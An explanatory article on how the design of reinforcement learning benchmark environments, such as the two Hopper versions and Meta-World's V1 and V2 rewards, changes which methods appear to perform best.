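# How the design of benchmark environments shapes which reinforcement learning methods appear to succeed

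## What a benchmark environment decides before a method is run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Researchers judge a new method mostly by comparing it with older ones on a shared set of test problems, called benchmark environments. The designer of each environment decides what earns reward, what the program can observe and do, and when an attempt ends. These decisions can change which method performs best.

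The learning program, called the agent, acts in an environment, such as a simulated robot on a floor or a video game. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, or as much of it as the designer makes observable, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, sometimes with later rewards counting for less.

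Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, writes such a problem as a Markov decision process, a bundle of five things: the possible states, the possible actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. The agent's goal is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted return, which Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, define as

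$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over randomness in the environment and the policy. All rewards after an episode ends are zero. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now, and at $\gamma = 1$ every reward counts in full. Many papers make the discount factor part of the problem definition, but Castro treats it as part of the agent and points out that the best policy changes with it.

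### Methods, policies and benchmarks

A method is a learning algorithm that takes in experience of an environment and produces a policy. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares the algorithm to a breed of laboratory rat and the policy to one rat in a maze. The experimenter times the rat on its way to the cheese to study how the breed learns, not to produce a rat that knows this maze.

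The cases below involve six families of methods. Value-based methods estimate the return that will follow each action and take the action with the highest estimate; the best known is DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual choice in robotics, adjust the policy directly to raise the expected return. Model-based methods learn to predict what the environment will do next and use the predictions to plan or practise. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) describes one such system, SimPLe, which trains a policy largely inside a learned video simulation of the game. Imitation methods copy recorded demonstrations of the task. Curiosity-driven methods add a reward for surprising events or rarely visited states, so that the agent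 keeps exploring. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, with no new interaction. The families overlap (SimPLe uses PPO for its practice), but they depend on different features of an environment, so its design can favour one over another.

An environment becomes a benchmark through the way people use it. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, define a benchmark as "a software library or dataset together with community resources and guidelines" that standardise its use, with performance measures fixed in advance so that researchers can rank algorithms. They contrast this with the simulator of an engineer who needs a controller for one particular robot. The engineer checks the simulator against the robot and tunes the learning algorithm until the controller works. A researcher using a benchmark wants the ranking and discards the trained policy.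 Atari games, for example, stand in for problems that are harder to specify, and a program that plays them well has little use in itself. Voelcker and colleagues' core requirement is therefore that an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should also do well on other environments with similar objectives.

Adjusting rewards and episode endings can be good practice when training a controller for a real robot, but it can distort results in a benchmark. An engineer can adjust them freely because the controller will be tested on the robot itself. A benchmark has no such later test, so the adjustments affect how the methods are judged.

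Much of the field's evidence comes from comparing methods on benchmark environments. Jordan and colleagues surveyed the 188 reinforcement learning papers they found at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine learning conferences, and counted the types of experiment in the 144 whose main contribution was not theoretical. Of these, 131 (91%) compared the performance of at least two methods on one or more environments, while only 51 (35%) contained an experiment designed to explain how a method works. If the environments bias the comparisons, most papers contain no other experiment that would reveal the bias.

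Random seeds and tuning are sources of error separate from environment design. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. Jordan and colleagues found that, with all environments weighted equally, the usual confidence intervals became trustworthy only at around 100 seeds per method and environment, whereas well-known papers have used one, three or five. Tuning can also change a comparison. Kaiser and colleagues first reported that SimPLe beat Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, in most games under a tight limit on experience. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for that limit, and each method led in 13 of the 26 games. More seeds and fairer tuning correct these errors, but they do not remove the effect of the environment, because running more seeds in one environment only measures more precisely how the methods rank there.

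### The choices an author makes

The table lists the main choices and one way each could help a particular kind of method. Experiments are needed to show whether a given benchmark has these effects.

| Choice | A way it could favour one kind of method |
|---|---|
| Reward terms | Rewards at most steps (dense rewards) suit policy-gradient methods, which need differences between attempts to learn from; rewards only on success (sparse rewards) give curiosity-driven methods their opening. |
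| Episode endings | Ending the episode when a robot falls (early termination) spares a model-based method from having to predict how a fallen robot thrashes about. |
| Time limit | A short limit returns the agent to the start often, which helps methods that explore by acting at random. |
| Action set | A few separate actions suit value-based methods, which compare all of them; continuous motor commands suit policy-gradient methods. |
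| Observations | A short list of positions and speeds is easier to predict than a camera image, to the benefit of model-based methods. |
| Randomness | Where the same actions always have the same result, an imitation method can succeed by replaying a demonstration. |
| Task selection | A set of tasks chosen because reward is rare in them favours curiosity-driven methods. |
| Score reported | A score taken after little experience favours fast learners, such as many model-based methods; a score for the final policy alone forgives costly exploration. |

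Robotics provides the clearest example of how much such choices can matter. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) took three simulated robots from a popular benchmark suite, removed one helpful design decision at a time, trained PPO in each modified environment, and tested every policy in the same plain version of the task. The humanoid robot scored 7,554 with all the helpful decisions in place. It scored 5,237 when PPO trained on a sparse reward, 705 without early termination, and 67 when the policy commanded the motors directly, with no scaling of its outputs. It scored 0 when the policy received the simulator's entire raw state instead of selected and rescaled measurements.

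The effects were mixed. A robot hand did far better when it trained towards a single goal position instead of many (141,155 against 38,777). Park and colleagues write that early termination helped all three robots, but their figures for the four-legged Anymal show no gain from it (−45 with, −43 without). They also make the broader complaint that benchmarks have already been shaped to work with PPO by the time researchers receive them. That is plausible, and it would disadvantage any method with other needs. But they trained only PPO, so their experiment measures how much PPO depends on the shaping and does not test whether another method would do better without it.

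*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) also used a single method, TD3, which trains a policy together with an estimate of the return. One test varied the range of poses in which a two-legged walker started each episode. A policy trained from nearly the same pose every time reached a return of 2,459 from that pose, but only about 10 from widely varied poses. A policy trained on varied poses reached 585 on them. A benchmark that starts every episode in nearly the same pose does not reveal the first policy's weakness.

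Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of the Atari games and found that which method scored higher could depend on the subset. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, varied the amount of play. After 100,000 interactions, the dueling network, a simple value-based design from 2016, had a median score of 0.23, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester. C51 and IQN, two later and more elaborate methods, had 0.09 and 0.05. By 200 million frames, the dueling network had lost its lead. The ranking at 100,000 interactions also depends on the choice of average. C51 has a slightly higher mean score than the dueling network, though the difference is about the size of the measurement error.

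An environment can come to favour one method without anyone intending it. Patterson and colleagues describe how this could happen with Pendulum, a small task in which the agent swings a pole upright. A researcher finds that DQN does surprisingly badly, so they shorten the episodes and randomise the starting position to make exploration easier, and DQN then learns. When the researcher adds a policy-gradient method for comparison, they test it in an environment they have already adjusted to make DQN work. Something similar happened with Mountain Car, a classic task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley and loses one point per step. The software library OpenAI Gym limited episodes to 200 steps to improve the results of neural-network learners. Patterson and colleagues consider a limit of at least 10,000 steps reasonable.

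### Standing and running: an invented example

Arithmetic alone can show a reversal. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it is upright (a survival bonus) and 2 more for each step it runs. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. One policy stands still and never falls, while another runs and has a 0.5% chance of falling at each step.

The stander collects 1,000 points. The runner's episodes last on average

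$$\frac{1 - 0.995^{1000}}{0.005} \approx 199 \text{ steps},$$

and at 3 points a step that makes about 596. Standing still wins easily. Now remove the survival bonus and leave everything else alone: the runner earns about 397 and the stander nothing. The ranking has reversed, though neither policy changed. The tipping point is a bonus of about half a point per step.

Other entries on the list of choices do the same work.

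| Rules | Standing still | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1, limit of 1,000 steps, a fall ends the episode | 1,000 | 596 |
| No bonus | 0 | 397 |
| Bonus of 1, limit of 500 steps | 500 | 551 |
| Bonus of 1, limit of 1,000 steps, robot set back on its feet after a fall | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Discounting reverses the ranking in this example. Under the original rules but with $\gamma = 0.99$, standing earns a discounted return of about 100 and running about 201, because most of the stander's advantage comes hundreds of steps into the future. Castro notes that benchmark scores are usually undiscounted sums, while most methods train on discounted ones. A method that learned to run, the better policy by the discounted measure, would therefore score lower on the benchmark than one that learned to stand.

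Which ranking is right depends on what the designer wanted. If the goal was to get a robot running, a high score for standing still is a small case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. If each fall breaks an expensive machine, the method that stands still may deserve to rank higher. The survival bonus determines how much reward an agent loses by falling, and the designer has to set it before any method runs.

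Reda and colleagues tested a real counterpart to this example. They trained TD3 on their two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step, then tested all the policies without the bonus. The walker did best by a wide margin with a bonus of 1, the default. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance and never took a step. Removing the bonus helped the runner in the arithmetic above, but here the walker fell forward because TD3 had too little to guide it towards a first basic gait. So a reward term affects both how finished policies rank and which policies a method can find. The second effect can differ between methods. An experiment with TD3 alone cannot show this, but Voelcker and colleagues could observe it when they ran several methods on two versions of a one-legged robot called Hopper.

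## Hopper: one robot task in two versions

Hopper is a simulated robot with a torso and a single leg, and its task is to hop forward without falling over. It appears in two popular benchmark suites, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, which the AI company DeepMind published in 2018. Both versions use the same physics simulator, MuJoCo, but their rules differ a great deal. Voelcker and colleagues observe that researchers often choose benchmarks by intuitive categories such as "legged robots", and by that standard the two Hoppers look like the same test.

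### The rules of each version

Gym's Hopper is a flat figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and the policy sets the torque at the three hinges between them. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit, now maintains Gym under the name Gymnasium. According to its documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the robot earns at each step

$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

The 1 is the survival bonus, $v$ is the forward speed of the torso in metres per second, and $a$ is the list of three motor commands, each between −1 and 1. The episode ends early if the torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise it ends after 1,000 steps, or 8 seconds of simulated time.

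The three terms differ greatly in size. The torque cost is at most 0.003 per step, or 3 points over a full episode. Standing still for the whole episode earns about 1,000 points, more than a quarter of the 3,800 reward threshold listed in the documentation. Reaching that threshold takes an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second.

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes a set of tasks designed to make scores easy to compare. Almost every task has a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and an episode of exactly 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return in these tasks is 1,000. Hopper's reward depends on the height of its torso and its forward speed. An extra joint in the torso gives the policy a fourth motor to control. If the robot falls, the episode continues, and the robot earns nothing until it gets up or the 1,000 steps run out.

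Voelcker and colleagues list the joint, the bounded reward and the missing termination as the important changes. The starting position is also an important change. Gym's Hopper starts almost exactly upright. The Control Suite's starts in a random configuration because Tassa and colleagues wanted to rule out memorised solutions. An adaptation of the task for another simulator, ManiSkill's *mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.hopper*, rotates the robot by a random angle of up to 180 degrees in either direction and sets each joint at random within its range. As a result, many of its episodes begin with the robot lying down or upside down.

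| | Gym | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | 3 | 4 |
| Numbers observed | 11 | 15 |
| Start | Upright, with tiny variations | Random configuration |
| Survival bonus | 1 per step | None |
| Reward for speed | Grows without a cap | Part of a reward that cannot exceed 1 |
| Torque cost | Very small | None |
| After a fall | Episode ends | Episode continues at zero reward |
| Episode length | Up to 1,000 steps | Always 1,000 steps |

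An untrained policy gets useful information from Gym's reward immediately, since falling at step 30 earns more than falling at step 20. In the Control Suite, an untrained policy can spend most of an episode on the floor, where nearly every action earns zero reward.

### Three methods on three Hoppers

Voelcker and colleagues trained three methods on Gym's Hopper, on the Control Suite's Hopper, and on a version of Gym's Hopper without early termination. They used 30 random seeds, took each method's settings from its original paper or standard code, and kept those settings the same in all three environments.

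SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy and an estimate of the return from each action, without learning to predict the environment. It rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, so that the robot keeps trying new movements. MBPO (model-based policy optimisation) adds neural networks that predict the next state and reward. It uses them to generate short imagined sequences, starting from states the robot has visited, and trains SAC on those sequences. ALM (aligned latent models) compresses the observations into a shorter internal description and learns to predict how that description will change. It trains the compression, the predictions and the policy towards one shared objective. MBPO and ALM both use SAC to choose actions, so the comparison mostly concerns what a learned model adds to SAC.

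| | Gym | Gym without termination | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solves the task | Similar return | Earns some reward but struggles |
| MBPO | Equal to SAC or better | Struggles | Earns nothing |
| ALM | Equal to SAC or better | Similar return | Earns nothing |

These results favour adding a model to SAC on Gym but leaving it out on the Control Suite, where moderate tuning did not fix the poor performance of MBPO or ALM.

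Early termination could explain the difference in results, because it removes fallen robots from the data that a model has to predict. MBPO's results fit that explanation, since its performance dropped when Voelcker and colleagues changed only the termination rule in Gym. But ALM did about as well on Gym without termination as with it, and still earned no reward on the Control Suite, so some other difference between the suites must have caused it to fail there. Voelcker and colleagues describe the modified Gym only as lacking forced termination. They don't say whether a fallen robot continues to collect the survival bonus, which affects how much reward a robot loses by falling.

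The starting position could account for some of the remaining gap. Reda and colleagues tested its effect using the method TD3 on a third Hopper, built for the PyBullet simulator. TD3's return fell from 2,300 when every episode began in nearly the same pose to 995 when they drew the starting joint angles from 40% of each joint's range. The robot, the reward and the termination rule stayed the same. The Control Suite's random starts probably make its Hopper harder in a similar way, but this does not explain why MBPO and ALM did worse than SAC. None of these studies varied the starts, the reward and the extra joint separately for all three methods.

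Not all model-based methods fail on the Control Suite's Hopper. TD-MPC2, a model-based method published in 2024, learns to predict in a compressed description, as ALM does, but uses the predictions to plan several steps ahead each time it acts. Voelcker and colleagues cite its strong performance on this task, where episodes never end early. They did not run it on Gym, because its code would have needed changes, possibly substantial ones, to handle episodes that do. SAC, MBPO and ALM were all first published with results on Gym. Each method was therefore developed under one suite's rule about falling, and its code was written for that rule.

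The two Hoppers also give different impressions of how far the field has come. In 2024, Voelcker and colleagues wrote that the best scores they knew of on the Control Suite version were about 500 out of 1,000. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* says that methods such as TD3 and SAC can solve even the most complex tasks in the Gymnasium set, and gives this as a reason to build harder ones.

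### Learning skills without a reward

The fourth method that Voelcker and colleagues tested, DIAYN, ignores the environment's reward. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a way to learn a set of distinct behaviours, or skills, before anyone has specified a task. A benchmark designer's choice of reward should therefore not affect DIAYN, but the method still depends on when episodes end.

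At the start of each episode, DIAYN picks a skill number $z$ at random and gives it to the policy, which acts on that number throughout the episode. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state $s$ and guesses which skill is running. In place of the environment's reward, the policy receives

$$r_z = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill, and $p(z)$ is the probability of picking that skill in the first place. With 20 equally likely skills, the policy earns 0 when the discriminator can do no better than chance and about 3 when it is certain. Each skill therefore has to lead to states that the other skills do not visit. DIAYN trains the policy with SAC, which also pushes each skill to act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable.

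On Gym's Hopper, Eysenbach and colleagues obtained skills for balancing, hopping forwards and backwards, and diving. Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Control Suite's Hopper, with their own implementation of DIAYN. In the run they illustrate, the robot moved straight into a contorted position and in nearly every case held it from about step 50 or 100 onwards. The positions mostly differed from one another, as the formula requires, but few people would call them skills.

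Both outcomes earn a high DIAYN reward under their own rules. Suppose a robot needs 50 steps to collapse into a heap that no other skill produces. In the Control Suite, it can then lie there for 950 steps at about 3 points each, or around 2,850 in total. In Gym, the fall ends the episode, so the same behaviour earns at most 150. Gym's limits on height and tilt also leave little room for 20 different motionless poses, but the observations include speeds, so the discriminator can more easily tell skills apart when they move in different ways.

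Eysenbach and colleagues knew that episode endings mattered. The term $\log p(z)$ does not depend on what the policy does, and they considered the case for dropping it. But without it, the reward could never be positive, and the best policy would end every episode as soon as possible. Keeping it makes the reward non-negative (as long as the discriminator beats chance), "encouraging the agent to stay alive". In Gym, this works as a survival bonus of up to 3 points per step, three times the size of the official one. They add that the term can be dropped in tasks such as Mountain Car, where the goal is to finish quickly. Anyone applying DIAYN therefore has to know something about the task to decide whether to keep the term.

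Early termination is probably not the full explanation. Eysenbach and colleagues also used DIAYN to train Gym's half-cheetah, a two-legged runner whose episodes do not end when it falls, and it learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. Voelcker and colleagues ran DIAYN on the Control Suite's Hopper, not on Gym's Hopper with termination removed, so the extra joint and the random starts may also have contributed to the static poses.

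The same question applies to other results of this kind. *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) describes another method that trains a group of policies to behave differently from one another. Hopping still emerged when Gym's reward was set to zero at every step, and the paper presents this as a sign that diversity is a strong signal for learning interesting skills. But the paper describes changing only the reward, so episodes may still have ended when the robot fell, which would have pushed the policies towards staying upright. Some imitation and offline methods benefit from Hopper's episode endings in a related way.

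### The survival bonus

TD3 needed the survival bonus to learn a first gait for Reda and colleagues' two-legged walker. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) removed the bonus because it hindered learning with their method.

Their method, augmented random search (ARS), is simple. The policy multiplies the observations by a table of weights to produce the motor commands. It uses no neural network, and for Gym's Hopper the table has 33 weights. ARS makes a small random change to all the weights and runs one episode with the change and one with its opposite. After trying several pairs, it shifts the weights towards the changes that brought higher returns.

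With the survival bonus in place, ARS found policies that kept the robot standing still for 1,000 steps. Under Gym's rules, this earns 1,000. Suppose a small change to the policy makes the robot move at 1 metre per second and fall after 100 steps, which earns about 200. ARS would then move away from that change, even though the robot has to move clumsily before it can learn to hop. Without the bonus, standing still earns 0 and the clumsy attempt earns about 100, so ARS would move towards the change. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it when they measured the final scores.

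They suspected that designers had added the bonus with stochastic policies in mind, which pick their actions partly at random. Such a policy never stands quite still, so it will discover movement by chance even while the bonus encourages it to stay upright. An ARS policy always gives the same command in the same state, so it can stand still. This is a guess, but it fits the behaviour of ARS.

After the change, ARS scored 3,047 on Hopper at one million steps, compared with about 2,300 for PPO, and 3,306 at two million, compared with about 3,000 for SAC. Mania and colleagues used the same three seeds to choose the settings of ARS and to produce its scores. They estimated the PPO and SAC scores from plots in earlier papers, so they did not test whether those methods would also have gained from training without the survival bonus. On the half-cheetah, which has no survival bonus to remove, SAC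 scored about 11,500 and ARS 5,024.

The bonus also distorts what counts as success. Gym's Humanoid, a simulated person, earns 5 points for each time step it stays upright, so standing still for a whole episode earns nearly 5,000. Mania and colleagues cite earlier work that measured learning speed by the time methods took to reach a score of 2,500 on this robot, or 5,280 in another case. A motionless robot passes 2,500 halfway through an episode. According to Mania and colleagues, it can exceed 5,000 by toppling forwards at the end. They set their own threshold at 6,000.

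The action set also affects how strongly the bonus favors standing still. In most locomotion benchmarks, the policy commands torques directly, and balancing takes constant adjustment. Reda and colleagues also tried actions that specify a target angle for each joint, with a simple controller computing the torques. Standing then requires only one constant set of angles, and TD3 was more likely to get stuck doing that. To get the walker past this stage, they first trained it from more varied starting poses. They add that the usual locomotion benchmarks suit torque control because their designers tuned the starting states and rewards for it.

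### Time limits

Episodes also end when time runs out. The time limit may be part of the task, or the robot may be meant to walk indefinitely, with the limit there only to give it fresh starts during training. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed with PPO that the two cases need different treatment, and that much existing code confused them.

In the first case, the policy needs the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues added it to PPO's observations on 19 Gym tasks and found marked improvements on several of them. On Hopper with a limit of 300 steps, the policy learned to leap forwards just before the limit and crash after the episode had ended. This strategy is right for a task that ends at 300 steps, but useless for a robot that has to keep going.

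In the second case, the method has to allow for the reward that would have followed. Many methods learn an estimate $\hat{v}$ of the return to come from each state, and correct it after every step towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, \hat{v}(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. After a fall no more reward will come, so the target is $r$ alone. A common mistake is to do the same when time runs out. Take a Hopper that earns a steady 3 points per step with $\gamma = 0.99$. The future is worth 300 to it, but the mistaken target at the last step is 3. The method then receives contradictory lessons about nearly identical states, because the robot's observations do not show how late it is. Once Pardo and colleagues had corrected this, PPO trained in episodes of only a few hundred steps produced a policy that could hop for at least a million, or about two hours of simulated time. The corrected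 version also beat ordinary PPO trained with the full 1,000 steps.

Pardo and colleagues also observed that PPO, trained with undiscounted rewards ($\gamma = 1$) and no information about the remaining time, learned to hold Hopper in place and collect the survival bonus. Removing the discount likewise made standing the better choice in the invented example of standing and running.

Reda and colleagues made the same correction with TD3 and found the largest gains on the half-cheetah and the four-legged Ant, which reach the time limit more often than robots that fall. The correction matters from the first episode in the Control Suite, where every episode runs to the limit, but in Gym's Hopper it matters only once a policy can stay up for 1,000 steps. Tassa and colleagues built their software to signal at the last step that the task could have continued. A method whose code doesn't use this signal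 will look worse on the Control Suite for a reason mostly unrelated to the method's central idea.

### Corrections to Gym's robots

The rules of Gym's own robots have changed. The documentation lists six versions of Hopper, v0 to v5. Version v5 corrected the survival bonus, which earlier versions gave on every step, even when the robot was already outside the permitted limits. Under the default rules, the episode ends on that step, so the error added one point per fall. One point is trivial in a return of 3,000 but matters more early in training, when the robot may fall after a dozen steps, and the Farama Foundation reports that the correction speeds up learning.

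Other robots in the set had stranger faults. A penalty for forceful contact had always come out as zero, and one two-footed robot had a friction value of 0.9 on its right foot and 1.9 on its left. The maintainers estimate that researchers have used these environments in hundreds if not thousands of papers. Methods tested on the same version all faced the same faults, so comparisons between them are not obviously unfair. It is riskier to compare a new score on v5 with one copied from a paper that used an earlier version, because part of the difference may come from the changed rules.

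### Whether the two versions should agree

Voelcker and colleagues tested whether the same method could learn a new policy in each Hopper environment. Their results might seem unsurprising, since the two versions have different joints, observations, rewards and starting poses. They raise this objection themselves and concede that it would be unreasonable to expect a policy trained on one Hopper to control the other. Their answer to the rest of the objection relies on their core requirement for benchmarks. If a method's success does not carry over to another robot of almost the same shape with almost the same goal, it is hard to say which other problems it does carry over to.

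The reply is convincing about rankings but less so about scores. The Control Suite version is harder because the robot may have to get up before it can hop, and a harder test can lower every score without being misleading. But greater difficulty alone probably would not put SAC ahead of two methods that had matched or beaten it.

Voelcker and colleagues contrast this with ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, where the ranking of methods stayed the same when other researchers tested them on new images. Hopper is a harder test, because those researchers tried to reproduce ImageNet's original procedure, while the designers of the Control Suite set out to do several things differently from Gym. A fairer counterpart would be a second Hopper built to Gym's rules with small changes to the body, and the methods might well keep their order on it. The experiment also covers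 only one robot, and rankings averaged over all the tasks in each suite could agree better than those on the two Hoppers do.

The results are still a reason to avoid the common practice of reporting that a method works on "locomotion" and mentioning the termination rule only in an appendix, if at all. Voelcker and colleagues ask researchers to discuss how the chosen benchmark affects the design of their method. For DIAYN, that would mean saying that the method may need early termination to produce movement. Mania and colleagues had already done something similar for ARS in 2018, when they explained why they removed the survival bonus and what happened when they left it in.

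## Meta-World: the same robot tasks under two reward functions

The Farama Foundation documents six versions of Hopper. The maintainers of Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks that many researchers use to compare methods, made a bigger change and documented it less thoroughly when they replaced all the reward functions. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had since compared scores from the old rewards with scores from the new ones. The team then reran several methods under both.

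### Fifty tasks for one arm

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) describes 50 tasks for a simulated arm at a table, such as opening a door, pushing a puck or inserting a peg. At each step the policy chooses how to move the gripper and how hard to close its fingers. It observes 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and of up to two objects. The actions and observations have the same format in every task, so a single neural network can control the arm in all of them. Training one policy on many tasks at once is called multi-task reinforcement learning, and researchers hope that practice at opening drawers will help the policy open doors.

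Most papers use one of two task sets. The smaller has ten tasks: reaching, pushing, picking up and placing an object, opening a door, pressing a button, inserting a peg, and opening and closing both a drawer and a window. The larger has all 50. The score is the success rate averaged over tasks. An attempt typically succeeds if the object ends up within a few centimetres of its target.

An untrained arm almost never puts a peg in a hole, so a reward given only for success would be very sparse. Methods therefore train on dense rewards. Changing the reward function in Meta-World changes what a method learns from but not how success is measured, whereas in Hopper the return was both the training signal and the score.

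### How the two sets of rewards work

The original reward functions, known as V1, all came from one formula for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The formula led the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, lower the gripper, close it, lift high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal, and come down. Rewards for other tasks left out the steps that did not apply, so the reward for reaching kept only the reaching part. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but in others a policy could maximise the reward and still rarely succeed.

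The later rewards, V2, have a mostly separate function for each task. Each function combines conditions such as "the gripper is holding the object". A condition has a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the arm has fully met it. Two conditions $a$ and $b$ that must hold together combine as

$$\frac{ab}{a + b - ab}$$

When $b = 1$, this equals $a$, so a condition the arm has already met no longer affects the reward. The designers then multiplied the result by 10.

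On pick-and-place, the V1 reward ranges from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, while the V2 reward ranges from 0 to 10. The V2 range is about the same on every task. Its designers knew from earlier research that unequal reward scales made multi-task learning much harder, and they wanted that difficulty to be a smaller part of the challenge.

Meta-World's designers also wanted PPO to be able to learn each task within 20 million steps, and could add conditions to a task's reward until it did. PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Park and colleagues complained that designers shape benchmarks to suit PPO, and Meta-World's designers say they did so.

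### A lead of 17 points

McLean and colleagues reran three methods that extend SAC to many tasks and differ in how the tasks share a network. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Soft Modularization, which divides the network into modules and uses a second network to set how strongly they connect for each task and situation. *PaCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) stores a few complete sets of weights and learns a different blend of them for each task. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* (Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo, 2023) introduced MOORE, in which several networks each produce a description of the situation. A mathematical step forces the descriptions to differ, and each task uses its own mixture of them.

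The table gives success rates in per cent. The "published" columns contain figures that McLean and colleagues took from earlier papers, and the other columns contain the team's own results.

| Method | Rewards behind published score | 10 tasks, published | 10 tasks, V1 | 10 tasks, V2 | 50 tasks, published | 50 tasks, V1 | 50 tasks, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOORE | V2 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |
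| PaCo | V2 | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| Soft Modularization | V1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |

MOORE's published score on ten tasks is 17 points higher than Soft Modularization's, but MOORE was trained with the V2 rewards and Soft Modularization with V1. When both train on V2, Soft Modularization leads by 1.7 points, which is too little to separate them with ten seeds each. When both train on V1, Soft Modularization leads by 10 points. PaCo's published score is about 14 points higher than Soft Modularization's, but PaCo trails by 11 points when both train on V2 and by 45 when both train on V1.

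On 50 tasks, MOORE's published lead of 12 points shrinks to less than a point either way. This result is less certain, because a second table in *Meta-World+* gives MOORE 72.0 on V2 instead of 65.3. With the higher figure, MOORE would still lead by about 6 points.

Mixed reward versions are only part of the problem. Sun and colleagues had noticed it in 2022, and reran the older methods on V2 before comparing them with PaCo. Their result for Soft Modularization on ten tasks was 63.0. Hendawy and colleagues copied that figure, which gave MOORE a lead of nearly 26 points with both methods on V2. But McLean and colleagues got 84.9 from Soft Modularization on V2, about 22 points more than Sun and colleagues. Since both groups used V2, the gap must come from another difference between their set-ups, such as the code, the settings or the amount of training. As in the dispute over SimPLe and Rainbow,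 a method's lead depended on how well someone had run its rival.

PaCo may also have been at a disadvantage in the reruns. When the error on one task explodes during training, PaCo leaves that task out of the update and resets the task's blend of weights. Without these safeguards, Sun and colleagues measured a success rate of 71.6, with very large differences between runs. McLean and colleagues probably ran PaCo without them too, since they list 71.6 as the published score when they check their replication, and their own result was 73.6. If so, 26.2 may understate what the full method can do on V1, where exploding errors are a particular danger.

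### Why the size of rewards matters

SAC's policy learns from the return estimates of a value network, or critic. In multi-task learning, one critic often serves every task. For a prediction $Q$ and a target $y$, it reduces the squared error $(Q - y)^2$ by changing its weights in proportion to

$$(Q - y)\,\nabla Q$$

where $\nabla Q$ says how the prediction responds to each weight. A bigger error therefore has a bigger effect on the weights.

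Suppose one task gives a reward of 1,200 per step, as V1 does for a completed pick-and-place, and another gives 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the long-run returns are 120,000 and 1,000. If the critic underestimates both by 10%, its errors are 12,000 and 100, and the first task produces gradients on the shared weights about 120 times as large. The critic will mostly learn the first task, and the policy will get poor guidance on the second. Yu and colleagues warned in the 2021 revision of their paper that unequal reward scales can bias a learner toward the tasks with large rewards.

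PCGrad, a method from 2020, deals with such conflicts directly. It computes the change in the weights that each task calls for, known as the task's gradient. If two gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ point in partly opposite directions, it removes the conflicting part of each:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j$$

In a network with two weights, a large-reward task might call for the change (100, 0) and a small-reward task for (−1, 1). Adding them gives (99, 1), which makes the small-reward task worse. PCGrad changes the first gradient to (50, 50) and the second to (0, 1), for a total of (50, 51). This still helps the large-reward task a great deal and no longer harms the small-reward one.

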